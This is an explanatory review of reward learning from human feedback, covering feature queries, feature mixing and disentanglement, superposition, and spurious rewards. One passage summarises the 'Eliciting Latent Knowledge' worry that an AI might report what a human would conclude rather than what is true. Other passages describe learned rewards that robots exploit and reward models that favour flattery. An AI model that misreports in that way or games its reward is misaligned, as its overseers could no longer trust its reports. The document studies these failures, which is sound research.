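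The robot looks for features the teacher may have neglected by measuring how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. People who attend to a feature tend to keep it within a narrow range. That range differs between features, so Merker and colleagues first simulate teachers who attend to each feature and teachers who ignore it, and record the variance for both. The robot then works out which set of neglected features best explains the variances in the demonstrations. The number of possible sets doubles with every feature, from 16 for four features to 256 for eight. To reduce that number, a language model first removes any feature that a typical person would not consider necessary for the task.

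High variance also doesn't show whether a person neglected a feature or is indifferent to it, so the robot names the feature and requests more demonstrations. For example, it says, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop." When it learns from the new demonstrations, it assumes a high β for the named feature and a low β for the others.

Twelve people tried this by guiding a real robot arm by hand. The robot requested demonstrations without comment, showed its own attempt first, or named the feature it was unsure about. Demonstrations given after the robot named a feature raised the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst trajectories in the test set. Those from the other two conditions lowered it by 0.018 and 0.016. However, only the feature-naming condition used the separate β values. When Merker and colleagues applied them to all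 three conditions, the differences were no longer significant, and without them even the feature-naming condition lowered the reward, by 0.017. Most of the measured benefit therefore came from the robot's assumption that people had attended to the named feature. Naming the feature did not significantly reduce people's workload, and only five of the 12 liked that version best.

Naming the feature did change what people did, but in different ways. They understood which feature the robot meant but not what they should demonstrate about it. According to the appendix of *Robots That Know What to Ask*, some participants thought they should demonstrate a safe working distance and went closer to the object than before, while others kept as far away as possible. When the feature was distance to a person, the standard deviation between participants was 0.022 when the robot did not name the feature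 and 0.099 when it did.

In their follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons. The robot keeps what it learned about well-demonstrated features, discards what it learned about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. This leaves it most uncertain about the neglected features, so when it chooses queries by information gain, it picks pairs that differ on those features. In simulations, this beat standard active learning by an average of 13.0% after five queries. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four queries in one set-up where a robot carried a sharp utensil near a person and a stove.

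The user study tested these corrected beliefs and the naming of features separately and together. Each improved the learned reward by a similar amount, and combining them improved it most. Naming the feature also reduced the workload people reported from about 25 to 17 out of 100, although they did not significantly prefer naming it. As in the first study, naming a feature changes how the robot interprets the answers, so it is unclear how much the answers themselves improved.

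Both papers start from a given list of candidate features, which in the experiments were simple quantities such as the distance from the robot's gripper to a laptop. The variance test could run on features without names, because it needs only their values. But the language model judges relevance from a written description, and the robot has to name the feature when it asks for help. The assumption that Basu and colleagues stated in 2018 is therefore still in use. Even a plain name can be inexact. In a kitchen demonstration for the follow-up, "distance to stove" meant distance to the centre of the cooktop, so the arm could pass near the stove's edge and still score well.

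### Revealing a preference or creating one

In Merker and colleagues' model, naming a feature raises β but doesn't change θ, so attention reveals a preference the person already had. Alternatively, the question may help create the preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews decades of research suggesting that people often construct preferences on the spot from whatever considerations are salient, and naming a feature makes it salient. Wu also cites experiments in which swaps had lasting effects. People's later choices of faces followed the swapped ones, and secretly reversing their political answers shifted how they intended to vote.

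Suppose two users both pass the laptop at varying distances. One cares about it but was watching the cup, and the other does not care about it. The robot tells both that it is uncertain about the laptop and asks them to focus on it. The first user now keeps clear of the laptop, and the second probably does too, because the robot seems to be asking for that. The robot then concludes that both care. To avoid this, the second user would have to keep ignoring the laptop right after being asked to focus on it. Merker and colleagues suggest first asking people whether a feature matters, which would make it easier to say no, but that question also draws attention to the feature.

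Neither of their user studies can show whether people know which feature drove their choice, because the experimenters told participants in advance what to care about, including keeping away from the laptop. Ghafouri and colleagues propose testing whether a preference is genuine by checking that it stays the same over time and under different wording, and that it predicts what the person does. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from ratings of harmful content, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts, although some of that change may come from losing those annotators' real opinions.

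Before anybody mentions the laptop, an experimenter could show people pairs of trajectories that differ visibly in their distance from it and in nothing else. People who choose at random probably do not care about that distance. If these same people keep well clear of the laptop once the robot has named it, the question has probably helped to create the preference. They may still be glad of it, since somebody who had never thought about spilling coffee on a laptop may well want the robot to avoid the risk. But the robot would be wrong to conclude that they had cared all along and had failed to show it in their earlier demonstrations.

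## How do features learned from raw sensor data differ from features people choose?

The feedback methods described so far all start from a list of named features or reasons that somebody has to write. Katz, Maleki and colleagues, in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, describe three ways such a list can fail. It can leave out something that matters or be too coarse to tell one user's taste from another's, or a feature in it can have the wrong mathematical form, like the earlier lane-keeping exponential. They suspect the list was too coarse in an earlier driving study, where hand-written features led to similar rewards for all participants. A neural network that builds its own features from raw sensor data could avoid all three problems, because nobody has to decide in advance what to measure.

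### From camera images to a reward

Christiano and colleagues trained a network of this kind to score play in Atari video games. Its input is the last four frames of the game, each 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers in total. The first four layers are convolutional, each with 16 filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the image and respond where the pixels fit their pattern. Each later layer finds patterns in the responses of the layer before it. A layer of 64 units then combines the results, and the predicted reward is a weighted sum of those units. This sum is the same linear reward as before, with the 64 units in place of φ and their output weights in place of θ. For simulated robots, where the input is a short list of numbers such as joint positions and speeds, two layers of 64 units were enough.

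The network's weights start at random values. To learn from a comparison, the network adds up its predicted rewards for each clip and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the totals into a probability for each answer. Gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that makes the person's answer more probable. Learning from demonstrations is similar, except that training raises the predicted reward of the demonstrated trajectories relative to others that the robot generates.

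Neither procedure specifies features. A unit may respond to cars because that helps predict people's answers, but it may just as easily respond to something that merely correlates with those answers. Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score on the screen because a network could have read the reward from it. In a racing game, they also covered the speedometer.

Recent systems start from much larger networks. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built a reward model for robots that handle objects on top of a vision-language model, a network that had already learned from images and text. They trained it further on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot. Given an instruction and a video, it predicts how far the task has progressed. Liang and colleagues made its training comparisons without new human labels, by pairing successes with failures, pairing videos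 with the wrong instructions, and playing parts of good videos backwards. Robots succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often with its rewards as with the best alternative. Small added networks compute the reward from the large model's internal activity, so there is no list of features to show a user.

### What learning from raw data costs

Learning the features and the weights together takes much more data than learning the weights alone. Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons for each simulated-robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, while Basu and colleagues used 20 queries to learn seven weights for a car in their user study. The tasks are too different to compare these numbers directly.

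An experiment with a robot arm shows the difficulty more clearly. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) gave a deep network 27 numbers, the positions of the arm's joints and of nearby objects, and trained it on an expert's demonstrations. When the true reward depended only on height above the table, the network eventually learned it well from at most ten demonstrations. They then added distance to a laptop to the reward, allowing up to 20 demonstrations, and then distance to a person, allowing up to 30. The network learned roughly where the laptop and the person were, but did not learn a good trade-off between the features. It was the baseline for their own method, in which people teach each feature separately, so they had an interest in beating it. However, they chose varied demonstrations for it and gave it more data points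 than their own method.

One explanation for the difficulty is that many rewards fit the same demonstrations. Someone who carries a cup around a laptop may want to protect the laptop, but a reward for keeping the cup upright, or for curved paths, fits that demonstration equally well. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes this kind of ambiguity as the main obstacle to wider use of reward learning.

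More varied demonstrations would gradually rule out a preference for curved paths, but they would not show which features the network uses, because different features can produce exactly the same reward.

### The same reward from different features

Take any invertible matrix A, that is, any linear way of mixing the features that somebody could reverse. Replace the feature list φ with Aφ, and replace the weights θ with A⁻ᵀθ, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. The reward does not change:

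(A⁻ᵀθ) · (Aφ) = θᵀA⁻¹Aφ = θ · φ

The Boltzmann and Bradley–Terry formulas depend on the features only through the reward, so two descriptions that give the same reward also give every choice the same probability. No number of demonstrations or comparisons can distinguish them. The features can be mixed in many ways, since a mixing matrix has 49 entries for seven features and 4,096 for 64 units.

In the earlier lorry example, a passenger choosing between hanging back and overtaking put a weight of 1 on speed s and 2 on distance d. Suppose a network had learned the features s + d and s − d instead. Weights of 1.5 and −0.5 would then give the same reward, because 1.5(s + d) − 0.5(s − d) = s + 2d.

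| | s | d | s + d | s − d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Hanging back | 4 | 8 | 12 | −4 |
| Overtaking | 7 | 6 | 13 | 1 |
| Points in favour of hanging back | −3 | 4 | −1.5 | 2.5 |

Hanging back comes out 1 point ahead with either pair of features, so the predicted probability of choosing it is the same.

The feature query does depend on the mixing. The formula of Basu and colleagues multiplies each feature's weight by the difference in that feature, and mixing changes both. When asked for a reason, the passenger says that the car kept further from the lorry. That is correct for the original list, where distance contributed 4 points, but on the mixed list s − d is the feature most responsible, with 2.5 points.

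Always translating "distance" as s − d would not solve this problem. Suppose two other drives have equal speeds, but one keeps 2 units further from the lorry. The passenger again says "distance", but this time s + d contributes 3 points and s − d only 1. The same honest reason corresponds to s − d for the first pair of drives and s + d for the second, so no fixed translation works.

The passenger could not answer in terms of the mixed features either. Some people might be able to use s − d if the designer described it as preferring speed to distance from the lorry. But s + d is high when the car is fast, far from the lorry or both, and passengers have no word for that. In a layer of 64 units, each unit could be a different mixture of everything the network measures.

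Answers to questions about features could in principle reveal the mixing, because different mixings imply different answers. But nobody can ask those questions without first describing the learned features.

### What limits the mixing

Penalties and priors narrow the possibilities, but not necessarily towards features that people would recognise. Christiano and colleagues used an L2 penalty, which grows with the sum of the squared weights in the network. It discourages stretching the features, but rotating them doesn't change the penalty. If the network divides s + d and s − d by √2, their weights become 2.12 and −0.71. The squares of these add up to 5, as do the squares of the original weights, 1 and 2. A bell-shaped prior centred on zero, with the same width in every direction, makes the two descriptions equally likely for the same reason.

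An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, favours rewards that use few features. It distinguishes between rotations, but in this example the mixed features get a lower penalty, 2.83 against 3. The lowest possible penalty is 2.24, which the network reaches by making one feature proportional to the whole reward and giving the other a weight of zero. The only answer to "which feature was responsible?" would then be that the passenger liked the drive better.

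Katz and colleagues define their written features so that higher values are better, so they allow only weights of zero or more. This constraint does not rule out the mixture, because s + d and d − s, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5, give the same reward, s + 2d.

In Christiano and colleagues' networks, units shrink negative values to a hundredth of their size. This makes free mixing harder, because a single unit usually cannot produce a mixture of values that have been through this step. Speed and distance could still be mixed, though. If the network adds a constant to s − d that keeps it above zero, it can represent both mixtures exactly, and the constant cancels out when it compares two clips of the same length.

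Assumptions about how the features vary can help more. If the original features are statistically independent and at most one follows a bell curve, independent component analysis can reverse a linear mixture, though it cannot determine the features' original order or scale. But speed and distance are not independent on real roads, because sensible drivers leave larger gaps at higher speeds. A network that starts from camera images can also mix features nonlinearly.

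### Can more sensor data separate the features?

A representation is disentangled if a change in one real factor, such as the distance to the lorry, changes only one of its numbers. A robot's cameras record far more data than people's comparisons ever will, but Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that data alone, without labels, cannot guarantee a disentangled representation.

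Their theorem assumes that two or more independent factors, z, generate the data. It proves that infinitely many functions f turn z into another set of factors, f(z), with the same probability distribution, where changing any original factor changes all the new ones. Both sets can generate the same images with the same probabilities, so a method that receives only images cannot determine which set is real. Features that match one set completely mix the factors of the other.

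A simple example of the theorem has two independent factors, s and d, that both follow a standard bell curve. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are also independent and follow the same curve, so the data would fit these combinations exactly as well as s and d. For other distributions, the functions have to transform the factors nonlinearly as well as rotate them.

*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data might still have structure that leads a method to the right factors. Locatello and colleagues looked for such structure by training more than 12,000 models. They tried six methods, each with six settings and 50 random starting points, on seven sets of simple images such as coloured shapes and cars. The settings and the random starting point seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no way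 to pick out the good models without knowing the true factors. This is strong evidence against the methods of the time, but the networks and images were small by current standards.

The theorem does not apply directly to reward learning, because comparisons supply labels. However, those labels concern only the reward. In the example, the network can learn from the passenger's comparisons that s + 2d matters, but not how to divide it into parts.

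Information about the factors themselves helps much more. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020), Locatello and other colleagues proved that pairs of observations can be enough to separate the factors if some factors stay the same within each pair and the learner knows how many changed, even if it does not know which. An engineer with a driving simulator could produce such pairs by moving only the lorry. The resulting features would be separate, but someone would still have to work out what to call each one.

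Other kinds of supervision only partly constrain which features a model learns. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives conditions under which a reward model for language can separate factors that matter to the reward from spurious ones, including that the learned factors vary in the same way in every environment. But the result recovers the relevant factors only up to an invertible transformation. For example, a model might learn to ignore an answer's length but still mix its accuracy and politeness in a single feature.

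Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, study feedback in which a person comparing two trajectories may also call them incomparable, for example because one is faster and the other safer. They start from known features and ask whether the learner can recover the separate objectives that the person builds from them. With two objectives, the learner can recover both, though not which is which, if it knows how strongly conflict between them leads the person to answer "incomparable". If it has to guess that strength, it may recover objectives that are partly mixed. With three or more objectives, infinitely many rotations and reflections of them fit the answers equally well. These results depend on their model of how people respond to conflict, but they show that a richer answer about whole trajectories does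 not necessarily separate the reasons behind it.

### Several concepts in one unit

Mixing features with an invertible matrix keeps their number the same, so anyone who found the matrix could undo the mixing. A network can also represent more concepts than it has units, which researchers call superposition. This works best when few of the concepts occur at the same time.

Suppose a network has two units to represent three concepts: a lorry close ahead, a wet road and a pedestrian. It can give each concept a direction in the plane of the two units, 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To detect a concept, the next layer takes the dot product of the units' values with the concept's direction and sets negative results to zero. If only the lorry is present, the units have the values 1 and 0, and the next layer correctly gets 1 for the lorry and 0 for the other two. If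 the lorry is on a wet road, the two directions add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the lorry and the wet road each register as 0.5 instead of 1.

Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic observed this behaviour in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using small networks and artificial data. A network with two dimensions represented only the two most important features when features were common. When features were rare, it represented five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

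In the driving example, the first unit responds to all three concepts, so it has no accurate short name. The three directions also add up to zero, so in any reward that is linear in the two units, the weights on the three concepts add up to zero too. Such a reward cannot penalise all three of a close lorry, a wet road and a pedestrian. A further layer could remove this limit, but the reward would then no longer be a weighted sum of these units, which the feature query assumes it is.

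Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo superposition by spreading a layer's activity over many more units. The amount of superposition will vary between reward networks. A 64-unit network that scores a simple video game may have more units than it needs, and so little superposition.

### One learned feature beside four written ones

Katz and colleagues combined four hand-written driving features, for lane keeping, speed, heading and collision avoidance, with a fifth that a small network learned from each user's comparisons. The network's inputs were the car's sideways position, heading, speed and distance to another car. Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 queries, 70 for training the networks and 30 for selecting the best ones. They then all answered the same 75 test queries.

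The learned feature improved predictions on the test set for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. A 2% gain is only one or two answers, and the small gains were mostly for drivers whose choices the written features already predicted well. The learned feature also made the cars' best trajectories more varied. They had been almost identical for nearly all drivers with the written features alone. Adding more than one learned feature brought no significant improvement.

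Katz and colleagues then tried to find out what the feature measured. They could not plot four inputs at once, so they varied one or two and held the others fixed. For the first driver, the feature's value peaked sharply when the car pointed straight along the road. Its value was lower close to the other car and outside the lanes, and highest just to the left of the other car. They interpreted this high point as a preference for maintaining speed and keeping up with traffic.

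The feature had the same value whether the other car was in front or behind because its inputs included distance but nothing that distinguished the two positions. With an added input that did distinguish them, the feature showed that this driver preferred to be in front. The extra input did not have the same effect for every driver.

An engineer with these plots can therefore partly read the feature, but no single name describes it. It measures much of what the written features for heading and collisions measure, plus something they do not. Katz and colleagues interpreted the plots themselves and did not test whether the drivers recognised the feature.

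The overlap with the written features may be a bigger problem for feature queries than the complexity. For some drivers, the learned feature favoured turning right, and the written heading feature had enough weight to cancel this out. That looks like the freedom in the derivation above. If h is the written heading feature, n is a learned feature and w_h and w_n are their weights, then for any number k

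w_h h + w_n n = (w_h + k w_n) h + w_n (n − k h)

The network can learn n − kh instead of n, as long as the weight on heading rises to compensate. Part of that weight then reflects a side effect of training rather than how much the driver cares about heading. If the driver names heading as a reason, the car will use the answer to adjust a weight that no longer means what the driver thinks it does. This happens even though a person wrote the heading feature and gave it a clear name.

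### Do networks arrive at human concepts anyway?

Features can be mixed mathematically in endless ways, but training might still favour the ones that people use. The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls a version of this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. Most details of a lorry make no difference to anything more than a few metres away, where only its position, speed and size matter. A brain or network that has to predict traffic with limited memory would benefit from a short summary of those properties, and human words may mostly name summaries of this kind. That would help explain why a child can learn a word such as "tree" from a handful of examples.

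The best-known experimental support comes from work on the Platonic representation hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the test behind the hypothesis, which used captioned images. For each image, the test finds the images that a vision model places nearest to it and the captions that a language model places nearest to its caption, then counts how many of these neighbours match. The overlap grew as the models became more capable. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" and extends the claim to the human brain, but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

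Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that network size inflates some of these similarity scores. Wider networks have more dimensions in which unrelated activity can match by chance. Deeper networks have more layers to compare, so there are more chances of a high score, and researchers often report only the best-matching pair of layers. Gröger and colleagues estimated the effect of chance by shuffling which caption went with which image, and counted only the similarity above that level. The convergence in measures of overall geometry then largely disappeared, but the overlap between neighbours remained.

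Shi and colleagues argue that this correction can remove a real trend when applied to the best-matching layers. For the LLaMA-1 language models, it changed a trend of 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its sign, so they consider overall convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that, besides differing in scale, one kind of measure compares which examples are neighbours while the other compares how far apart they are.

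*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives a different reason for caution. Among language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, untrained models were more alike than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612, out of a maximum of 1), so some of the similarity comes from shared design. The models also converged mainly in how they processed input, and not in the later stages that turn it into a decision. Language models alone are not enough evidence to assume that reward models for robots behave the same way, but if they do, the units that feed directly into the reward would be among the least likely to converge.

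Even complete convergence would not be enough for feature queries. The strongest form of agreement in this debate is agreement on all the distances between examples, and rotating the features doesn't change those distances. For example, the two lorry drives are √13 apart whether the axes are s and d or their sum and difference divided by √2. A robot and a passenger could therefore arrange every possible drive in the same way even if no single unit in the robot's network represented distance to the lorry. Convergence would still make that concept easier to find, because it would correspond to some direction in the robot's features, and a modest number of labelled examples might be enough to locate it.

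*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center, considers a worst case in which an AI describes the world in terms that do not correspond to human ones. The AI guards a diamond and predicts what the security cameras will show. To find out what it knows, people train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using cases in which they are sure of the answer. The AI could fit this training equally well by translating its internal description into human terms or by predicting what a person would conclude from the evidence. These two methods give different answers when a thief has fooled the cameras. If the translation is complicated, training may well produce the second method.

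This argument is about what could happen, and the report has no measurements of how much real networks' concepts differ from human ones. But the problem can arise even if the differences are small. A designer might call a learned feature "distance to other cars" because it agrees with passengers' judgements on every test drive. If the feature actually measures how small other vehicles look on camera, the name will be wrong when the car meets a motorcycle, which looks smaller than a car at the same distance.

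## What is lost, and what still works, when nobody can read the features?

A car can ask its passenger about features that nobody has managed to read, but a passenger who doesn't understand the descriptions will guess or decline to answer. If a description is clear but wrong, an honest answer will mislead the car. A car that asks only for comparisons avoids both problems, but it may learn to reward something that is only correlated with what the passenger wants, and nobody could tell by inspecting its features.

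### Guessing and skipping

Basu and colleagues simulated users who were better or worse at naming features than the car's model assumed. The car interpreted their feature answers using a rationality coefficient of 2.5, while their actual coefficient ranged from 0 (random answers) to infinity (no mistakes). The users' comparisons were always correct. As their feature answers became less reliable, the car's performance fell from its level with perfect answers towards its level with comparisons alone.

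This suggests that asking about unreadable features only wastes the passenger's time, but the perfect comparisons probably protected the car from bad answers. A perfect comparison rules out every set of weights that predicts the opposite choice, and no feature answer can bring those weights back. Real comparisons contain mistakes, so bad feature answers can do more damage.

In the earlier worked update, the car considered weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), and the comparison alone raised its belief in the first set from 0.50 to 0.53. Suppose the first set is correct, but the passenger does not understand the two features and chooses between them by tossing a coin. If the toss gives feature 1, the belief rises to 0.80. If it gives feature 2, the belief drops to 0.04. The average is 0.42, which is worse than the 0.53 the car had without asking.

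These errors do not cancel out over many queries. One guess of each kind leaves the odds on the true weights about seven times lower than no guesses would. A passenger with the true weights should name feature 1 in 97% of answers, so an even mixture of answers fits those weights badly. It fits the other set much better, since that set predicts 27%. In general, random answers shift the odds towards weights under which no feature stands out, whatever the passenger cares about.

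Skipping avoids this, because "I don't know" leaves the belief at 0.53. In the simulation where Basu and colleagues allowed skips, the probability of the exact true weights after 40 queries rose from 0.012 to 0.016. But skipping only helps if people realise that they don't know. The shoppers gave reasons for choosing between identical stockings, and most of the annotators whom Wu asked to justify answers they had rejected also gave reasons. If a designer knows that the features have no usable descriptions, dropping the question is safer than relying on passengers to skip it.

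### A wrong name is worse than none

Suppose a passenger cares only about speed. The car has learned the features s + d and s − d, where s is speed and d is distance to other cars. A designer has labelled the first feature "speed", and the label would look right in any test where the drives differ mainly in speed. The car assigns a probability of 0.50 to the true reward, s, and 0.50 to a wrong one, s + d.

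It shows the passenger two drives. Drive A is faster by 1 and closer to other cars by 0.5, so it scores 0.5 higher on s + d and 1.5 higher on s − d. The passenger chooses A and gives speed as the reason. As before, the rationality coefficient is 1 for comparisons and 2.5 for features.

| | True reward: s | Wrong reward: s + d |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on s + d (labelled "speed") | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weight on s − d | 0.5 | 0 |
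| Reward of A minus reward of B | 1 | 0.5 |
| Probability of preferring A | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Weight × difference for s + d | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Weight × difference for s − d | 0.75 | 0 |
| Probability of naming s + d | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Belief before the query | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Belief after "A" | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Belief after "A, because of speed" | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The comparison slightly favours the true reward, because a passenger who does not mind the smaller gap is more likely to choose A. But the passenger's stated reason is stronger evidence for the wrong reward. Under the true reward, s − d contributes three times as much to the preference as s + d, so the car expects a passenger with that reward to name s − d. When the passenger says "speed", the car records s + d and concludes that they probably want distance as well. If the car's features had been s and d, correctly named, the same answer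 would have lowered its belief in the wrong reward to 0.42.

Five answers like this would raise the belief in the wrong reward above 0.99, whereas five comparisons without reasons would lower it to 0.31. A car with the wrong reward would not go 1 unit faster if that brought it more than 1 unit closer to other cars, although this passenger would always accept that trade.

Trusting feature answers less reduces the damage but does not prevent it. With a coefficient of 1 instead of 2.5, the car's belief in the wrong reward still reaches 0.58, and any value above zero is worse than ignoring the reason. The coefficient allows for random mistakes by the passenger, but this passenger made none. A careful passenger does more harm than a careless one because they give the misleading answer every time.

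### Accurate predictions from the wrong reward

A network can also predict people's comparisons well for the wrong reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a box large enough for toys. If every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, a reward for redness fits the answers as well as a reward for size. Colour is then a spurious feature, and a robot trained to seek it may choose a small red box over a large blue one.

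In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem with simulated robots. For each task, they took a robot that had learned from the true reward and made it act at random to varying degrees, which produced 324 trajectories of very different quality. They compared every pair of trajectories, using the true reward to decide which was better, and so obtained 52,326 error-free comparisons. A network learned a reward from these comparisons, and its inputs included everything it needed to work out the true reward. A new robot then practised for a million steps to maximise the learned reward.

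| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success rate with learned reward | Success rate with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the failing robot scored higher on the learned reward than the robot trained on the true reward did, so poor training of the robots does not explain these failures.

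In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast, because high speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data. In the feeding task, the network rewarded a low signed distance between the spoon and the mouth when it should have used the absolute distance. The two are the same in front of the face, where most of the training trajectories approached. Behind the head, the signed distance becomes negative, so the learned reward was higher when the spoon moved past the mouth. The new comparisons did not reveal these errors because they came from the same kinds of trajectory as the training data. When the robots then practised, they entered situations that the training data hardly covered.

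More comparisons helped feeding much more than the other tasks. Going from 780 to 52,326 comparisons raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in reaching. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical reason why more data may not be enough. In its simplified model, preferences depend on a weighted sum of features. The learner comes to rely on a spurious feature if it is more common in preferred options or varies together with a feature that matters. Both are properties of the situations in which people make comparisons, so collecting more comparisons in the same situations does not remove the problem.

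Tien and colleagues simulated two imperfect users, one who got about 3% of comparisons wrong and another who skipped pairs in which both trajectories were bad. The rewards learned from these users predicted new comparisons at least as well as the reward learned from a perfect user, but the robots performed far worse. Skipping a whole comparison is therefore riskier than skipping a feature question, perhaps because the network then sees too few examples of bad behaviour.

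Tien and colleagues looked for the causes of these failures by calculating how much each input affected the learned reward. They could interpret the results because the inputs had names, such as the speed of a joint or the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. The same calculation for a camera image would only show which pixels affected the reward.

The names also helped the researchers look for remedies. Removing inputs irrelevant to the true reward greatly improved the reaching arm. It did not help with feeding, where the network's main error was to use a relevant quantity in the wrong form. In the scratching task, more data, a larger network and the removal of irrelevant inputs all failed. Performance rose sharply only when the network received an extra input recording whether the robot had scratched successfully. High-level features that people define can therefore help the network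 learn, even if nobody asks questions about them.

These results come from simulated users and small networks, and the problem did not appear in every case. In a simple running task, where the reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, the rewards learned from the two larger sets of comparisons were roughly right.

### A spurious feature in a commercial product

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a spurious feature that reached ChatGPT users. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time. The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI then found that 66.7% of mentions of "goblin" came from an optional "Nerdy" personality that accounted for only 2.5% of responses.

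The cause was a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality's playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, the signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without them. Although the signal applied only to that personality, the habit spread to other answers, probably in part because OpenAI reused some of the model's output as training data.

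In March 2026, the company retired the personality. It also removed the reward signal from training and filtered out examples with creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anybody found the cause, so the company had to add an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins in its coding tool.

The account does not specify whether human comparisons, written rules or both produced the reward signal, so it is weaker evidence about learning from human feedback than about rewards in general. It still shows that even a very readable feature can be hard to trace to the reward. Anybody can recognise the word "goblin", and a simple program can count it, yet OpenAI took months to make the connection. A preference for answers that sound slightly too certain would be much harder to notice.

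Less conspicuous spurious features also appear in reward models trained on human comparisons. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested four such models on length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They rewrote answers to increase one feature while keeping the others as similar as possible, then compared the models' choices with those of human judges. On average, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's.

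For jargon, the models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. A small imbalance in the training data may have contributed. When only one of two answers used jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time.

### What comparisons can still do

People can answer comparisons without knowing any of the features, and a robot can direct its comparisons at particular features without naming them. In one condition of the second user study by Merker and colleagues, which all 12 participants tried, the robot discarded its beliefs about neglected features without telling people which ones. This correction still improved the learned reward. Only the additional benefit of naming the features depends on being able to describe them.

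The robot also needs to know which features people have neglected. In the study, the experimenters supplied that information, but the variance test could estimate it without feature names. Only excluding irrelevant features relies on descriptions. In simulations, Merker and colleagues found that excluding them helped, but that much of the gain came from discarding misleading beliefs about neglected features. Much of the method could therefore work with unnamed features.

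Judgements without reasons can also convey preferences that people find hard to describe. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected 2.8 million texts together with real decisions about them, such as prizes, editors' selections and readers' votes. They predicted the decisions once using only criteria that they could write as programs or describe in words, and once also using a network that learned directly from the texts and decisions.

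By one estimate, written criteria can capture at least 85% of the shared preference in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, but closer to 61% in some creative writing and peer review tasks. Giving the written criteria more weight also made the predictions capture less of the preference that the criteria did not cover.

A network with unnamed features could learn some of what the criteria miss. However, a preference that nobody can describe is hard to tell apart from a spurious pattern. Spangher and colleagues screened their data for spurious features, but they claim only to have ruled out other explanations for the gap, not to have measured tacit knowledge directly.

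### Personal weights on unnamed features

A system can even adapt to one person without being able to describe what that person likes. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, train a network on comparisons from many people. The network learns one set of features φ for everybody and separate weights w for each person h. The reward is a weighted sum, as in the driving example:

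r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y)

Here x is the user's request and y is the language model's answer. For a new person, the system keeps the features φ fixed and learns only that person's weights w_h from a few comparisons. This is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting which of two outcomes will occur, and it is much easier than learning the features and weights together.

Barreto and colleagues tested the method on 60,829 training pairs of AI answers, using a small language model from Google. They defined 13 measurable properties of answers, such as length and the number of adverbs, and simulated users who liked or disliked each one, which allows for 8,192 different users. The system did not receive the 13 properties and had to learn its own features from the users' choices.

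With 32 learned features and only 10 comparisons from each new user, the method correctly predicted the choices of 500 new users about 70% of the time. Thirty comparisons were enough to adapt well, and more brought only slight improvements. When the method used the personal rewards to choose the best of up to 40 answers, the simulated users preferred its choices to those of a reward model that scored answers the same way for everyone.

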